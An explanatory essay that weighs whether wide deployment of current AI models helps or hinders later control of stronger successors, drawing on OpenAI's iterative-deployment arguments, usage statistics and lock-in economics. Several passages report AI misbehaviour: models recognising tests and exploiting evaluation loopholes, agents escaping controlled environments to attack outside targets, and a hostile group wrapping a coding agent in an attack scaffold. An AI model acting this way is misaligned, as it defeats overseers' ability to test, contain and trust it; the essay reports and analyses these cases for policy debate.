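# Does widespread deployment of today's AI models help or hinder control of stronger successors?

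## The question and what it compares

More than a billion people have access to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, and these companies are building much stronger ones. Some observers think widespread use helps developers, governments and the public learn how to control the stronger models. Others think it will make later limits harder to impose, because people come to depend on AI, political interests form around it, and it gets built into other technical systems.

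The models considered here are general-purpose systems, each of which can write text and code, answer questions, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Deployment means making such a model available for real use by the public, chosen customers or the developer's own staff. Diffusion is its subsequent spread through workplaces, homes, products and public bodies. A developer decides when to deploy a model, but diffusion results from millions of separate decisions that nobody coordinates. A successor is a later model that is markedly more capable than those now in public use.

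### Forms of deployment

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Most of what a developer can do after a release depends on who has a copy of that file.

| Form | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | What the developer can observe | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | The developer | All use, if it keeps logs | An instruction to staff |
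| Chosen partners | A few named organisations under contract | Usually the developer | Most use, within the contract's terms | Ending a few contracts |
| Paid interface | Any business or programmer with an account | The developer or a cloud company | Requests and replies, but not the product around them | Cutting off access, which breaks customers' products until they switch |
| Free consumer product | Anyone who signs up | The developer | Conversations, within its privacy rules | Shutting down or replacing the service |
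| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Everyone who has downloaded it | Almost nothing | No known method |

With a paid interface, a customer's software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, so the weights stay with the developer. Internal use counts as deployment because staff use the model for real work, which can include work on its successor.

Only releasing open weights is strictly irreversible. In every other case somebody can turn off access, though a company with paying customers might not. Turning off access doesn't erase what people learned while they had it. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, discusses scaffolds, the software, tools and instructions that people wrap around a model to extend what it can do. Once the recipe for a scaffold is public, it spreads freely,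 and someone who loses access to one model can try the same recipe on another.

Open weights raise a further problem because a published model can become more capable after its release. For example, users can get better answers by spending more computation while the model is answering. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which this let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. So when a developer publishes a model's weights, it doesn't yet know how capable the model will become, and it can't recall the model later.

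### Technical control and public control

"Control" covers two things here, and a single release can strengthen one while weakening the other. Technical control is the ability of a developer or operator to make a model act as intended, notice when it does not, and stop it. Public control is the ability of governments and other institutions to set and enforce limits on models.

In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a customer's behalf. Goemans and colleagues, citing Anthropic's own account, use the case to show how bad actors can build a model into hostile systems. An episode like this gives a developer a record of how a capable attacker works, which it could hardly get in a laboratory. The developer can use that record to build detectors and decide which accounts to close, which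 improves its technical control.

Suppose that ten thousand companies have meanwhile built the same agent into their billing, testing and customer support, and a legislature is considering a bill that would allow the suspension of any model that fails a safety test. Each of those companies has a reason to oppose the bill, or to ask for an exemption long enough to make it ineffective, whether or not the agent is safe. The release therefore also weakens public control over the same months.

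The reverse can also happen. A chatbot scandal might lead a legislature to act even if engineers learn nothing from it about how to build safer models.

The two kinds of control depend on each other. A government can order a company to shut down a model on the company's own servers, and the order can work because the company is able to shut it down. Once thousands of strangers have the weights, no single recipient of such an order could carry it out.

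### How widely people use AI

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, alone has more than a billion users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1 billion active users by the end of July, the latter according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). In early November, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) covered an interview in which OpenAI's Adam Fry said the count had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months. The company's latest figures, which the Chinese outlet DoNews reported in December, citing Bloomberg, are more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying ones (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which also gives the February figure). Roughly one user in twelve pays, so most people use AI as a free consumer product.

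These counts come from the company itself and cover a single product, and a weekly user may have typed only one question. Use also varies widely by country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

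The standard measure of AI use by American businesses is a Census Bureau survey sent out every two weeks. In the most recent reading, 25.0% of US establishments use AI, according to a Goldman Sachs note that Lichtenberg (2026) reported on December 4 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The overall figure was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

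Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 don't work, because the Bureau changed its question that month. It had asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traced the effect on companies with 250 or more employees. About 12% answered yes in September 2025, and about 30% did under the broader wording by February 2026. The share reached about 40% by October 2026, but this later rise wasn't caused by the change in wording. Since October 19, 2026, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms about their use of "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% reading probably includes answers to this newer wording, and nobody knows yet how much difference it makes.

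Employees report more use than businesses do. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to polling by the firm Gallup presented in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A quarter earlier, the figures were 52% and 15%, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026). Polling by the research group Epoch AI with Ipsos shows a much steeper rise among all adults, not only those at work. The share using AI at least six days a week went from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. The polls count different people and different uses, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but it's plausible that much of the recent growth is happening outside work.

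At least in workplaces, many more people use AI than use it heavily. Fewer than a third of the employees who use AI at work use it every day, and many of the others would probably only be inconvenienced if they lost it tomorrow. This matters for both sides of the disagreement, because an occasional user can still contribute to learning by running into a failure the developer has never seen, while dependence requires something closer to daily use.

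### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), long before today's AI models. Avoiding a technology's harms requires that somebody knows about or foresees them, and that the technology can still be changed. Collingridge argued that these two conditions tend not to hold at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a passage that *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) reproduces. By the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive because the technology has become part of the economy and ordinary life.

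*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains how this happens. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology as they use it. Over years of use, its risks become clear enough to show what controls would be desirable. But by then, groups with an interest in the technology press politically for its continuation and obstruct those controls. On this account, the dilemma is hard to escape by waiting for the right moment, because the same process produces both the knowledge and the obstruction.

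Those who think deployment helps control emphasize the first half, the early ignorance. If nobody knows what a model will do, the remedy is to find out while models are still fairly weak. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment (releasing increasingly capable models in sequence to learn from the use of each) starts from this reasoning. The premise that nobody knows what a model will do has decent support. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers cannot predict every way people will use their models. Bengio and colleagues found that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until the model is in use.

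Those who think deployment hinders control emphasize the second half, the late rigidity. They can accept everything in the previous paragraph and still object that knowledge is of little use to a government that can no longer act on it. This objection appeals to the broader idea of path dependence, in which early choices narrow later ones.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Waiting for conclusive data about AI risks can leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work. Collingridge's formula doesn't include the second risk. Rules can become entrenched too, so a hurried law is not automatically the cautious option.

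Collingridge's dilemma also doesn't quite fit this question. It concerns one technology over its lifetime, so people learn about the same technology they want to control. Here they learn about today's model and want to control its successor. Both the optimistic and pessimistic arguments therefore depend on assumptions that don't follow from the dilemma. The optimistic argument depends on lessons from today's models carrying over to stronger ones, and the pessimistic argument depends on the habits, contracts and lobbies formed around today's models protecting stronger ones as well.

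Collingridge's own answer was to prefer choices that stay easy to correct if they turn out badly, rather than to try to forecast better. By that standard, the form of a deployment may matter as much as its size. A model on a developer's servers with a hundred million casual users could be easier to correct than an open-weight model with a hundred thousand.

### The alternatives to wide deployment

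Whether wide deployment helps or hinders control depends on what would happen without it, and people on the two sides often have different alternatives in mind.

One alternative to wide deployment is limited release, in which a developer opens a model only to vetted organisations or widens access step by step (a staged release). Wide deployment is hardest to justify against this alternative, because those partners will already have found many of the failures. Its defenders have to explain what the next hundred million users would add. One possible answer is evidence about what Goemans and colleagues call diffusion effects, the combined effects of many models in use and interacting, which nobody can predict by examining one model. If a few models dominate, a subtle flaw in one of them can appear everywhere that model is used. If AI agents fill a financial market, one failure can set off others.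 A small trial won't reveal these effects because it won't cause them, so part of what people learn from wide deployment is about hazards that it creates.

The case for wide deployment looks stronger when the alternative is internal use only. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff doesn't create a large group of users who might lobby against limits on it. But regulators, academics and the public then learn little about the model beyond what the company chooses to disclose, while staff can still use it for serious work, including work on its successor. This could leave public control weaker than a wide release would.

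Slower development is a different kind of alternative because it concerns how quickly models are developed rather than how widely they are released. A developer could offer today's model to everyone and then wait longer before building the next. People would have more time to study each generation and turn what they learn into rules, but dependence would also have more time to become entrenched. Someone on either side of the disagreement could favour slower development without changing their view of wide release.

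The effect of holding back a model also depends on who makes the decision. If one company holds back while its rivals release, AI still spreads through the rivals' models, some of which may have open weights. Open models can perform closely enough to closed ones for this to matter. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, outperformed Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One company's restraint may therefore do little to reduce society's dependence on AI, and the company loses what it would have learned from its own users. The tradeoff is better for a government that can limit all the developers within its reach at once, though developers elsewhere could still release models.

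## The case that deployment helps

OpenAI is the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, and its public statements since 2022 contain most of the argument. OpenAI argues that a developer can't foresee through laboratory testing every way people will use a model or every way it will fail. Real use reveals many of these, and the developer then fixes what it can and builds monitoring to catch the rest. Meanwhile, companies, governments and ordinary users get experience with AI while it is still fairly weak, so the world is better prepared when a stronger successor arrives.

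The argument covers both technical and public control, and it could succeed for one and fail for the other.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers and researchers access to GPT-3, one of its early language models, through an online interface. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is OpenAI's review of the next two years. The company had prepared mainly for misleading political content and malware, but it stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, such as sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

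One of OpenAI's precautions also turned out to address the wrong problem. The company capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs then found that such caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk. Laboratory work alone would probably not have corrected this mistake, because it was about what people would want to do with the model.

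Existing academic tests weren't much help either. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although real users ask for free text. OpenAI therefore built its own classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and used them to detect violations and filter its training data. This is a fairly direct example of how lessons from a deployed model can affect later models.

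The company also found a commercial reason to do safety work. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' intentions. The research was aimed at long-term safety, but developers overwhelmingly preferred the model to the original GPT-3. If customers generally want models that do what they ask, an AI company has an incentive to fix many of the failures it finds. But OpenAI warned that safety and profit would sometimes conflict, because more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would reduce immediate profit.

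This is good evidence that deployment reveals misuse nobody planned for, though it comes from OpenAI, which was defending its own policy, and includes no rates of misuse before and after the changes. It's weaker evidence about larger effects, because OpenAI admitted that its several internal studies of its models' impact on society often left it with more questions than answers. Most of the misuse it described was also mild enough that finding out afterwards was acceptable.

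In 2023, after holding back GPT-4 for more than six months to study it, OpenAI repeated that laboratory research could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology. It also said its best safety work had come from its most capable models, because they follow instructions better and are easier to steer. If safety research needs strong models, that is a reason to build them, but it is a reason to release them only if outsiders' use adds something the company's own staff can't supply.

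A developer can also learn only from what it can observe. Some of OpenAI's business customers with strict privacy requirements use an option called Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a 2026 newsletter, previewed a system that would automatically analyse these customers' content, discard it, and keep only narrowly defined signals of abuse. This should help catch kinds of abuse the company already knows about. It seems less suited to discovering new ones, which is the main way real use is supposed to help.

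### Continuous and discontinuous progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the clearest statement of when deployment should help. It contrasts two views of the path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

If AI progress is discontinuous, AI systems solve toy problems until, at some moment, they can change the world. In that case, developers can learn little from today's systems about the dangerous one. The best they can do is practise for that moment by treating weak systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it initially held back its model GPT-2.

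On the view that AI progresses gradually, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI writes that in this case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The company compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, in which people who expected a sudden jump saw damage to safety while those who expected gradual progress saw an opportunity to learn.

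The argument relies on continuity in two ways. First, if the next model is only somewhat stronger, its failures will probably resemble the current model's, and similar remedies will probably work. Second, though OpenAI leaves this mostly implicit, people can learn from a failure only if they survive it, and if capabilities rise in small steps, the first serious accident should be only somewhat worse than the accidents before it. Neither assumption would be safe after a large jump in capabilities.

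The AI blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that releasing models was helpful on net at the time, given proper precautions, but rejects the continuity assumption. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, among the plausible jumps in OpenAI's products. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods stop working and capabilities make such failures much more dangerous. He thinks these two changes could easily happen together, because rising capability helps cause both.

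This objection can apply even if capabilities rise smoothly. Suppose that models get steadily better at noticing when they are being tested. A safety test that relies on the model not noticing might work for several generations and then stop working. So "progress is continuous" can mean that capabilities rise smoothly, or that safety methods degrade gradually enough for people to see it happening. The argument for deployment depends on safety methods degrading gradually, but most evidence about benchmarks is about capabilities.

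OpenAI partly concedes this, describing insights from earlier models or different training methods as "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also described reasoning models such as o1 as a new paradigm, but still proposed to learn how to make them safe by studying their use in the world. OpenAI therefore treats continuity as a working assumption, even for models it considers new in kind.

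The company also allows for exceptions. If a model's risks become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, OpenAI says it may:

- test the model in secure, controlled settings
- deploy it in a constrained environment
- limit it to trusted users
- release tools or technologies that the model developed, and keep the model itself private.

With the last option, a company might publish a vaccine design without letting anyone query the model that produced it. OpenAI adds that anyone thinking of releasing a model's weights openly should consider how a malicious party could modify the model, for example by training it further. The policy thus favours release by default, and its effect depends heavily on when the company makes exceptions.

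thezvi thinks iterative deployment is worthwhile only if a developer uses it partly to work out when to stop. He also thinks a developer can responsibly be much more aggressive when it keeps the weights, since it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI's chief executive went some way towards accepting a stopping condition in April, writing in *Our principles* that he expected periods when developers, governments and international agencies would have to solve serious safety problems before OpenAI could proceed further (Altman, 2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the company cancelled the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had failed OpenAI's safety tests. Testing before deployment, rather than deployment itself, revealed the failure and changed the release decision.

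### Adaptation and resilience

Deployment can teach a developer about its own models, but the developer can't fix its competitors' models, and some harms will get through anyway. A second argument for deployment is that society should become harder to harm, and that it does so through contact with AI.

Altman presents this as an expansion of iterative deployment. He argues that society has to deal with each level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time." He gives examples that concern defense. A future model may make it easier to create a new pathogen, and no single laboratory can prevent that, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models get better at hacking, people need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

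Adaptation of this kind can be more robust than a technical fix. A bank that accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity might switch to another check once fraudsters start using cheap voice-cloning software. The new check would protect it against both today's clones and much better ones, whatever model makes them. A filter that a developer trained to recognise cloning requests on one model might not work on the next. So adaptation could still be valuable if AI progress is less continuous than OpenAI expects, at least where there is a defence that doesn't depend on the details of the attacker's model.

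*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes the idea more precise. It takes the spread of an AI capability as given and examines how to reduce the resulting harm. Society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. For fraud, criminal penalties might deter some attempts, a second check on large payments might block others, and compensation might repair some of the losses. The paper proposes adaptation as a complement to limits on developers, since such limits get harder to maintain as more developers reach the same capability. The proposal assumes that an affordable defence exists and that institutions can put it in place before the harm becomes severe. These assumptions are more plausible for fraud than for an engineered pandemic.

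A dangerous capability tends to appear first in a few expensive models and only later in cheap ones that almost anyone can obtain. In 2025, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the time in between an adaptation buffer and argued that governments should use it to prepare, because they probably can't prevent the spread indefinitely. Her argument depends on the buffer being long enough to be useful and on somebody outside the leading companies noticing when it begins.

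Toner's idea supports early access for people who build defences more than it supports public release. If the buffer is the time before almost everyone has a capability, releasing that capability to everyone on the first day leaves no buffer. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* similarly argues that those who defend governments, companies and critical infrastructure need the best tools available when they need them, in the US and, where appropriate, in allied countries. A developer could meet that need with a few thousand vetted accounts. To justify a public release on the same grounds, it would have to argue that the defenders are too numerous to vet or too hard to identify in advance. That's plausible for small businesses facing fraud but much less so for laboratories working on vaccines.

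*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most optimistic version of the adaptation argument. They consider AI a normal technology in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which were also important. They reject treating it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. In their account, new technologies change the world only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, which usually takes decades. Institutions would then have time to adapt, and resilience would be a better policy than trying to keep AI in a few hands.

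Adoption so far only partly fits this account. Most US businesses still don't use AI, but ChatGPT has gained users very quickly. More importantly, the account assumes that people will continue to set the pace. If a successor can carry out long projects without waiting for firms to reorganise, their slow adoption might provide little protection.

It's also doubtful that wide use produces resilience by itself. It can reveal where a hospital or a water company is vulnerable, but somebody still has to pay for the repairs. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm, would make resilience its next major programme, after a first $100 million of grants in life sciences. Such a programme would be unnecessary if wide use were enough.

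### Experience and democratic judgement

Another argument for wide use is democratic. Rules for AI involve tradeoffs, such as those between privacy and monitoring or between convenience and safety. People who have used a technology can judge these tradeoffs better than people who have only heard about it from its makers and critics. In a democracy, a great many people should be able to make these judgments, so they should have access to AI.

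OpenAI stated the central premise in 2022, when it called first-hand experience with advanced AI invaluable for understanding what it can do and what it implies. In 2026 the company connected democracy to resilience, arguing that companies alone shouldn't govern the most advanced models and that democratic institutions should have a meaningful role in shaping how developers deploy them. That argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't by itself establish that voters who use ChatGPT will decide better.

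Altman gives another reason for deployment, which is to spread power. He describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies use and control superintelligence and one in which that power is decentralised among people, and he wants to put general AI into as many hands as possible. This argument has some force if the alternative is that only a developer's staff can use its best model. But access to a product gives people only limited power. A company that runs the model on its own servers can change the terms or withdraw the service, and even a billion users have no vote on what it trains next.

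The premise about experience is most convincing for rules about the products people use. A parent who has watched a chatbot give a confident wrong answer about a child's medicine can probably say something useful about whether it should carry warnings. That experience helps little in judging a rule for a model that can break into company networks, and it could even mislead. Several years of harmless homework help might make a strict rule for such a model look absurd, although those years are weak evidence about a model with different abilities. So the democratic argument also depends on carry-over, because users have to learn something that applies to successors, such as how quickly models improve or how often developers' assurances turn out to be wrong.

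### Drug trials and the burden of proof

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objected in a 2023 article for The Hill, *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs*, that no drug company could behave as OpenAI does. Altman had said that "gradual iterative deployment" was the best way to address AI's safety problems. Mizrahi argued that nobody would take a drug company seriously if it said the same about a drug with known safety problems and urged people to start taking it now to get a feel for the future. Drug companies first test a treatment in a controlled setting on volunteers who have given informed consent, and must show that it is safe and effective before they can sell it for general use. Mizrahi wanted AI companies to meet the same requirements.

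He complained partly that the phrase is empty, because releasing a product repeatedly does nothing to fix it. OpenAI's account of GPT-3 is a reasonable answer, since it describes changes the company made to policies, detection systems and training data between releases. The complaint about consent and the burden of proof is harder to answer.

The best available reply starts from Mizrahi's own observation that researchers continue to study drugs after approval, in phase-four trials, to learn about long-term effects and effects in a larger population. Medicine therefore also relies on wide use to find what earlier trials missed. AI may need this more than medicine does. A drug has a fixed composition and a stated purpose, so researchers can recruit people who resemble its future patients. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and some of its worst risks come from people who set out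 to abuse it, such as fraudsters and spies, who don't volunteer for trials. A developer can hire testers to imitate them, but OpenAI's early mistakes about GPT-3 suggest that developers can easily guess wrong about what abusers want.

This reply seems partly right, since it would be unreasonable to demand complete proof of safety before any release. But phase four comes after three earlier phases and after an outside regulator has judged the results, so the analogy supports staged release under supervision better than it supports giving a new model to everyone. It also doesn't address consent, because the victim of an AI-assisted scam may never have used AI. The purposes also differ, since doctors use a phase-four trial to study the drug that patients are taking, whereas OpenAI defends deployment partly as a way to learn about the next model, which is more like selling one drug to find out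 how to make a stronger one safe.

In October 2026, David Robinson raised a similar objection in an essay in *The Atlantic* after resigning from OpenAI. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," he wrote in a passage Constantin quotes, but he argued that this approach no longer works as AI becomes more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and layers of backup, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

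Robinson's main examples were AI agents that escaped from their controlled environments and attacked outside targets. OpenAI's own failure of this kind happened during testing, so it isn't evidence that releasing models to the public causes harm. But on Robinson's account, it is evidence that by 2026, six years of iterative deployment hadn't taught OpenAI to handle its stronger models carefully enough internally.

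In Japan Today's summary of the essay, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (2026), Robinson also raised the problem of models that detect tests. This can support either side, because it means a developer has more to learn from deployment but knows less about what it is deploying. The first consideration probably matters more for a model that can do little damage, and the second for one that can do a great deal.

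OpenAI has since moved towards its critics on the burden of proof, at least in words. On November 30, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called it imperative to continue building smarter AI but also favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that progress past successive capability thresholds should require a demonstration of sufficient safeguards. This is closer to the rule for drugs than to learning by release. In a commentary with the same title, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether he is right depends largely on who sets the thresholds and who judges the demonstration.

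### What could count against the argument

The argument for deployment rests on several factual assumptions, some of which could be false without defeating it. If the public learns little, for example, developers might still learn a lot. But the argument does require that failures remain recoverable, because learning from mistakes is no use after a mistake that nobody can undo.

1. **Use reveals serious failures that testing and a small release would have missed.** Evidence against this would be a record in which developers or early testers already knew about most of the serious failures that later occurred in public.
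2. **Developers fix what they find.** The same kind of failure recurring over several generations of models, after the developer had identified it, would count against this.
3. **Lessons carry over to stronger models.** This would look doubtful if safeguards that worked on one model regularly failed on the next, or if new models had dangerous failures with no recognisable precursor in earlier ones.
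4. **Failures stay small enough to recover from.** A single irreversible disaster would refute this. Short of that, near misses whose potential harm grew much faster than the defences against them would be a strong warning.
5. **Institutions turn experience into protection.** If well-publicised incidents repeatedly led to no change in laws, security practices or purchasing, then society would be getting the exposure without the adaptation.
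6. **Somebody can and will stop when the lessons are bad.** Contrary evidence would include a developer releasing a model that had failed its own safety tests, or a government finding that it couldn't remove a dangerous model from use.
7. **Deployment doesn't use up the time it is meant to provide.** If revenue and competition from wide release brought successors forward by more than the lessons improved preparation for them, deployment would hinder control even if every individual lesson were real.

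## The case that deployment hinders

People who think deployment hinders control can accept that developers and regulators learn from deployment. They object that limits become harder to impose as use continues, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Economists and political scientists have explained in some detail how this can happen.

Organisations could find it expensive to stop using a model, especially once they have lost the staff who used to do the work. Other systems could come to depend on the model. Companies that earn money from AI could become powerful enough to block limits on it.

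### Increasing returns

The economic part of the argument relies on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which buyers choose between technologies that each improve with adoption.

For example, suppose half of buyers prefer technology A by 10 points, the other half prefer B by as much, and each technology gains one point of value with every new user. Buyers arrive in random order, and at first they all take their favourite. But if chance puts A more than 10 users ahead, even buyers who prefer B will choose A, so A gets every new user from then on. A small subsidy for B at the start could have tipped the market toward it. Once A leads by 40 users, a government would have to pay buyers who prefer B more than 30 points each to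 choose it, and everyone else more than 50.

Arthur concluded that an economy can get stuck with a technology that may not be the efficient one, and that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily displace it. This is called lock-in, and it happens when past choices have made an alternative too costly to adopt.

Pierson (2000) extended the idea to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. He uses "path dependence" for processes in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely, because switching to an alternative gets harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from a half to two thirds. Once the urn holds 1,000 balls, another draw changes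 the mix by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the early draws largely settle the outcome, although nobody can predict it beforehand.

Pierson takes from Arthur four conditions that produce increasing returns, and AI plausibly meets all of them:

- **Large set-up costs.** A company that has spent a year connecting a model to its records wants to spread that cost over many years of use.
- **Learning effects.** Staff get better at using the model, and they find new uses for it.
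- **Coordination effects.** The model becomes more useful as other companies write software that works with it.
- **Adaptive expectations.** People choose what they expect others to choose, so a student who expects every employer to use AI learns to work with it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that path dependence matters only if somebody could have chosen better at the time. They argue that markets make such mistakes rare, because investors can profit by backing a better technology until it wins. Pierson grants that this has considerable merit for firms choosing products, but points out that it fails when investors can't capture the benefits, as is often the case with safety. An investor can profit from a model that customers like better, but has much less to gain from one that is easier for a government to switch off.

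### What it costs to stop

A customer who gives up a model can move to another company's model or do without one. Moving may be fairly easy, since most models take in text and return text, but the customer still has to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and retrain staff. The R Street Institute's short commentary *The political economy of artificial intelligence* reports that businesses building on large models all complain of high switching costs. It gives no figures, so this is weak evidence.

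Public control probably depends more on how much companies would lose by doing without AI than on how easily they can switch models. If a regulator suspends one unsafe model, its customers can move to a rival, and easy switching reduces their losses. If a limit covers every model above some level of capability, they have no such rival to move to. Each company will then weigh its own loss against the harm it would itself avoid under the limit. Since most of the harm prevented would have fallen on others, a company can have good business reasons to oppose a limit that would benefit society.

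It is much harder to stop using AI once the people who used to do the work have left. Imagine an insurer that lets a model handle claims and cuts its claims staff from 200 to 20 over three years. The insurer can switch the model off in a minute, but hiring and training 180 people could take years, and most of those who could have taught them are gone. Human skills can start to decline even before a model can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which expectations about future AI lead people to invest less in human skills now.

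Lost skills also create demand for successors. If the insurer loses its model and has no claims staff, it will look for another model, and the best replacement may be newer and stronger. It could have avoided this by keeping a trained team and rehearsing the handover, but it would have paid for expertise it rarely used while its competitors saved the money.

Technical integration spreads the problem beyond the original customer. *Path Dependence*, an entry in EH.Net's economic history encyclopedia, gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting railways use it. Other companies' products connect to an AI model in a similar way. A hospital might buy scheduling software from a supplier that uses a transcription service that runs on the model, and the hospital's managers might not know this. A regulator considering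 suspending the model then can't easily find out what else would stop working, which is a reason to delay.

Governments can sometimes break this kind of deadlock. The philosopher Petr Jedlička discusses the same example in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). Parliament settled Britain's "gauge war" with an act of 1846, and the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones in the United States. But a government that wants to limit AI may face a harder task, because both countries were choosing a common standard for their railways, not trying to have fewer of them.

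These economic mechanisms mainly protect models already in use, which leaves a significant gap in the argument about successors. A law against releasing a much stronger model would not disrupt the insurer's current model or the hospital's schedule. Customers would have reason to object if they had planned around upgrades, if the developer was about to retire the old model, or if foreign competitors could get the new one. Otherwise, they could depend on today's model and still support limits on the next. The political mechanism doesn't have this gap, because a developer that expects its future revenue to come from stronger models has a direct interest in being allowed to release them.

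### How use creates political interests

Policy feedback is political scientists' term for the way a policy, once in force, changes the politics around it. An example is the pensions the US government paid to Union veterans after the Civil War. As the benefits grew, more veterans joined the Grand Army of the Republic, their main association, which then set up a committee in Washington to lobby for pensions. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson identified two ways this happens. Policies give political actors resources and incentives, and they provide information and cues that shape how people interpret the world.

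An AI release isn't a government policy, so the theory applies only by analogy, but the analogy seems fairly close. Revenue from a product gives its developer resources for lobbying, and the product gives customers an incentive to protect their access. It also provides cues, since someone who has used a chatbot daily for three years may come to see it as an ordinary household service and a proposed restriction as an intrusion. The theory applies directly where governments buy AI services or subsidise data centres.

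In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson set out a theory of why some of these interests carry more weight than others, which he summarises in *collective action* (Olson, 2008), an entry in an economics dictionary. When a large group would benefit from a law, each member gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so most will leave the work to others. Small groups can more easily get their members to contribute, while large groups need what Olson called selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part.

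Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety law would cost five developers $1 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $20 each. The public would gain $6 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the law is worth passing. But each company could sensibly spend many millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone would give up a day's work for $20, so the companies are likely to win.

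Olson's argument also somewhat weakens the view that wide use blocks control. The roughly one billion people who use chatbots are a huge, scattered group with a small stake each, so we would expect them to organise no better to defend AI than the public does to limit it. A group like this presses politically for or against a policy only if somebody mobilises it.

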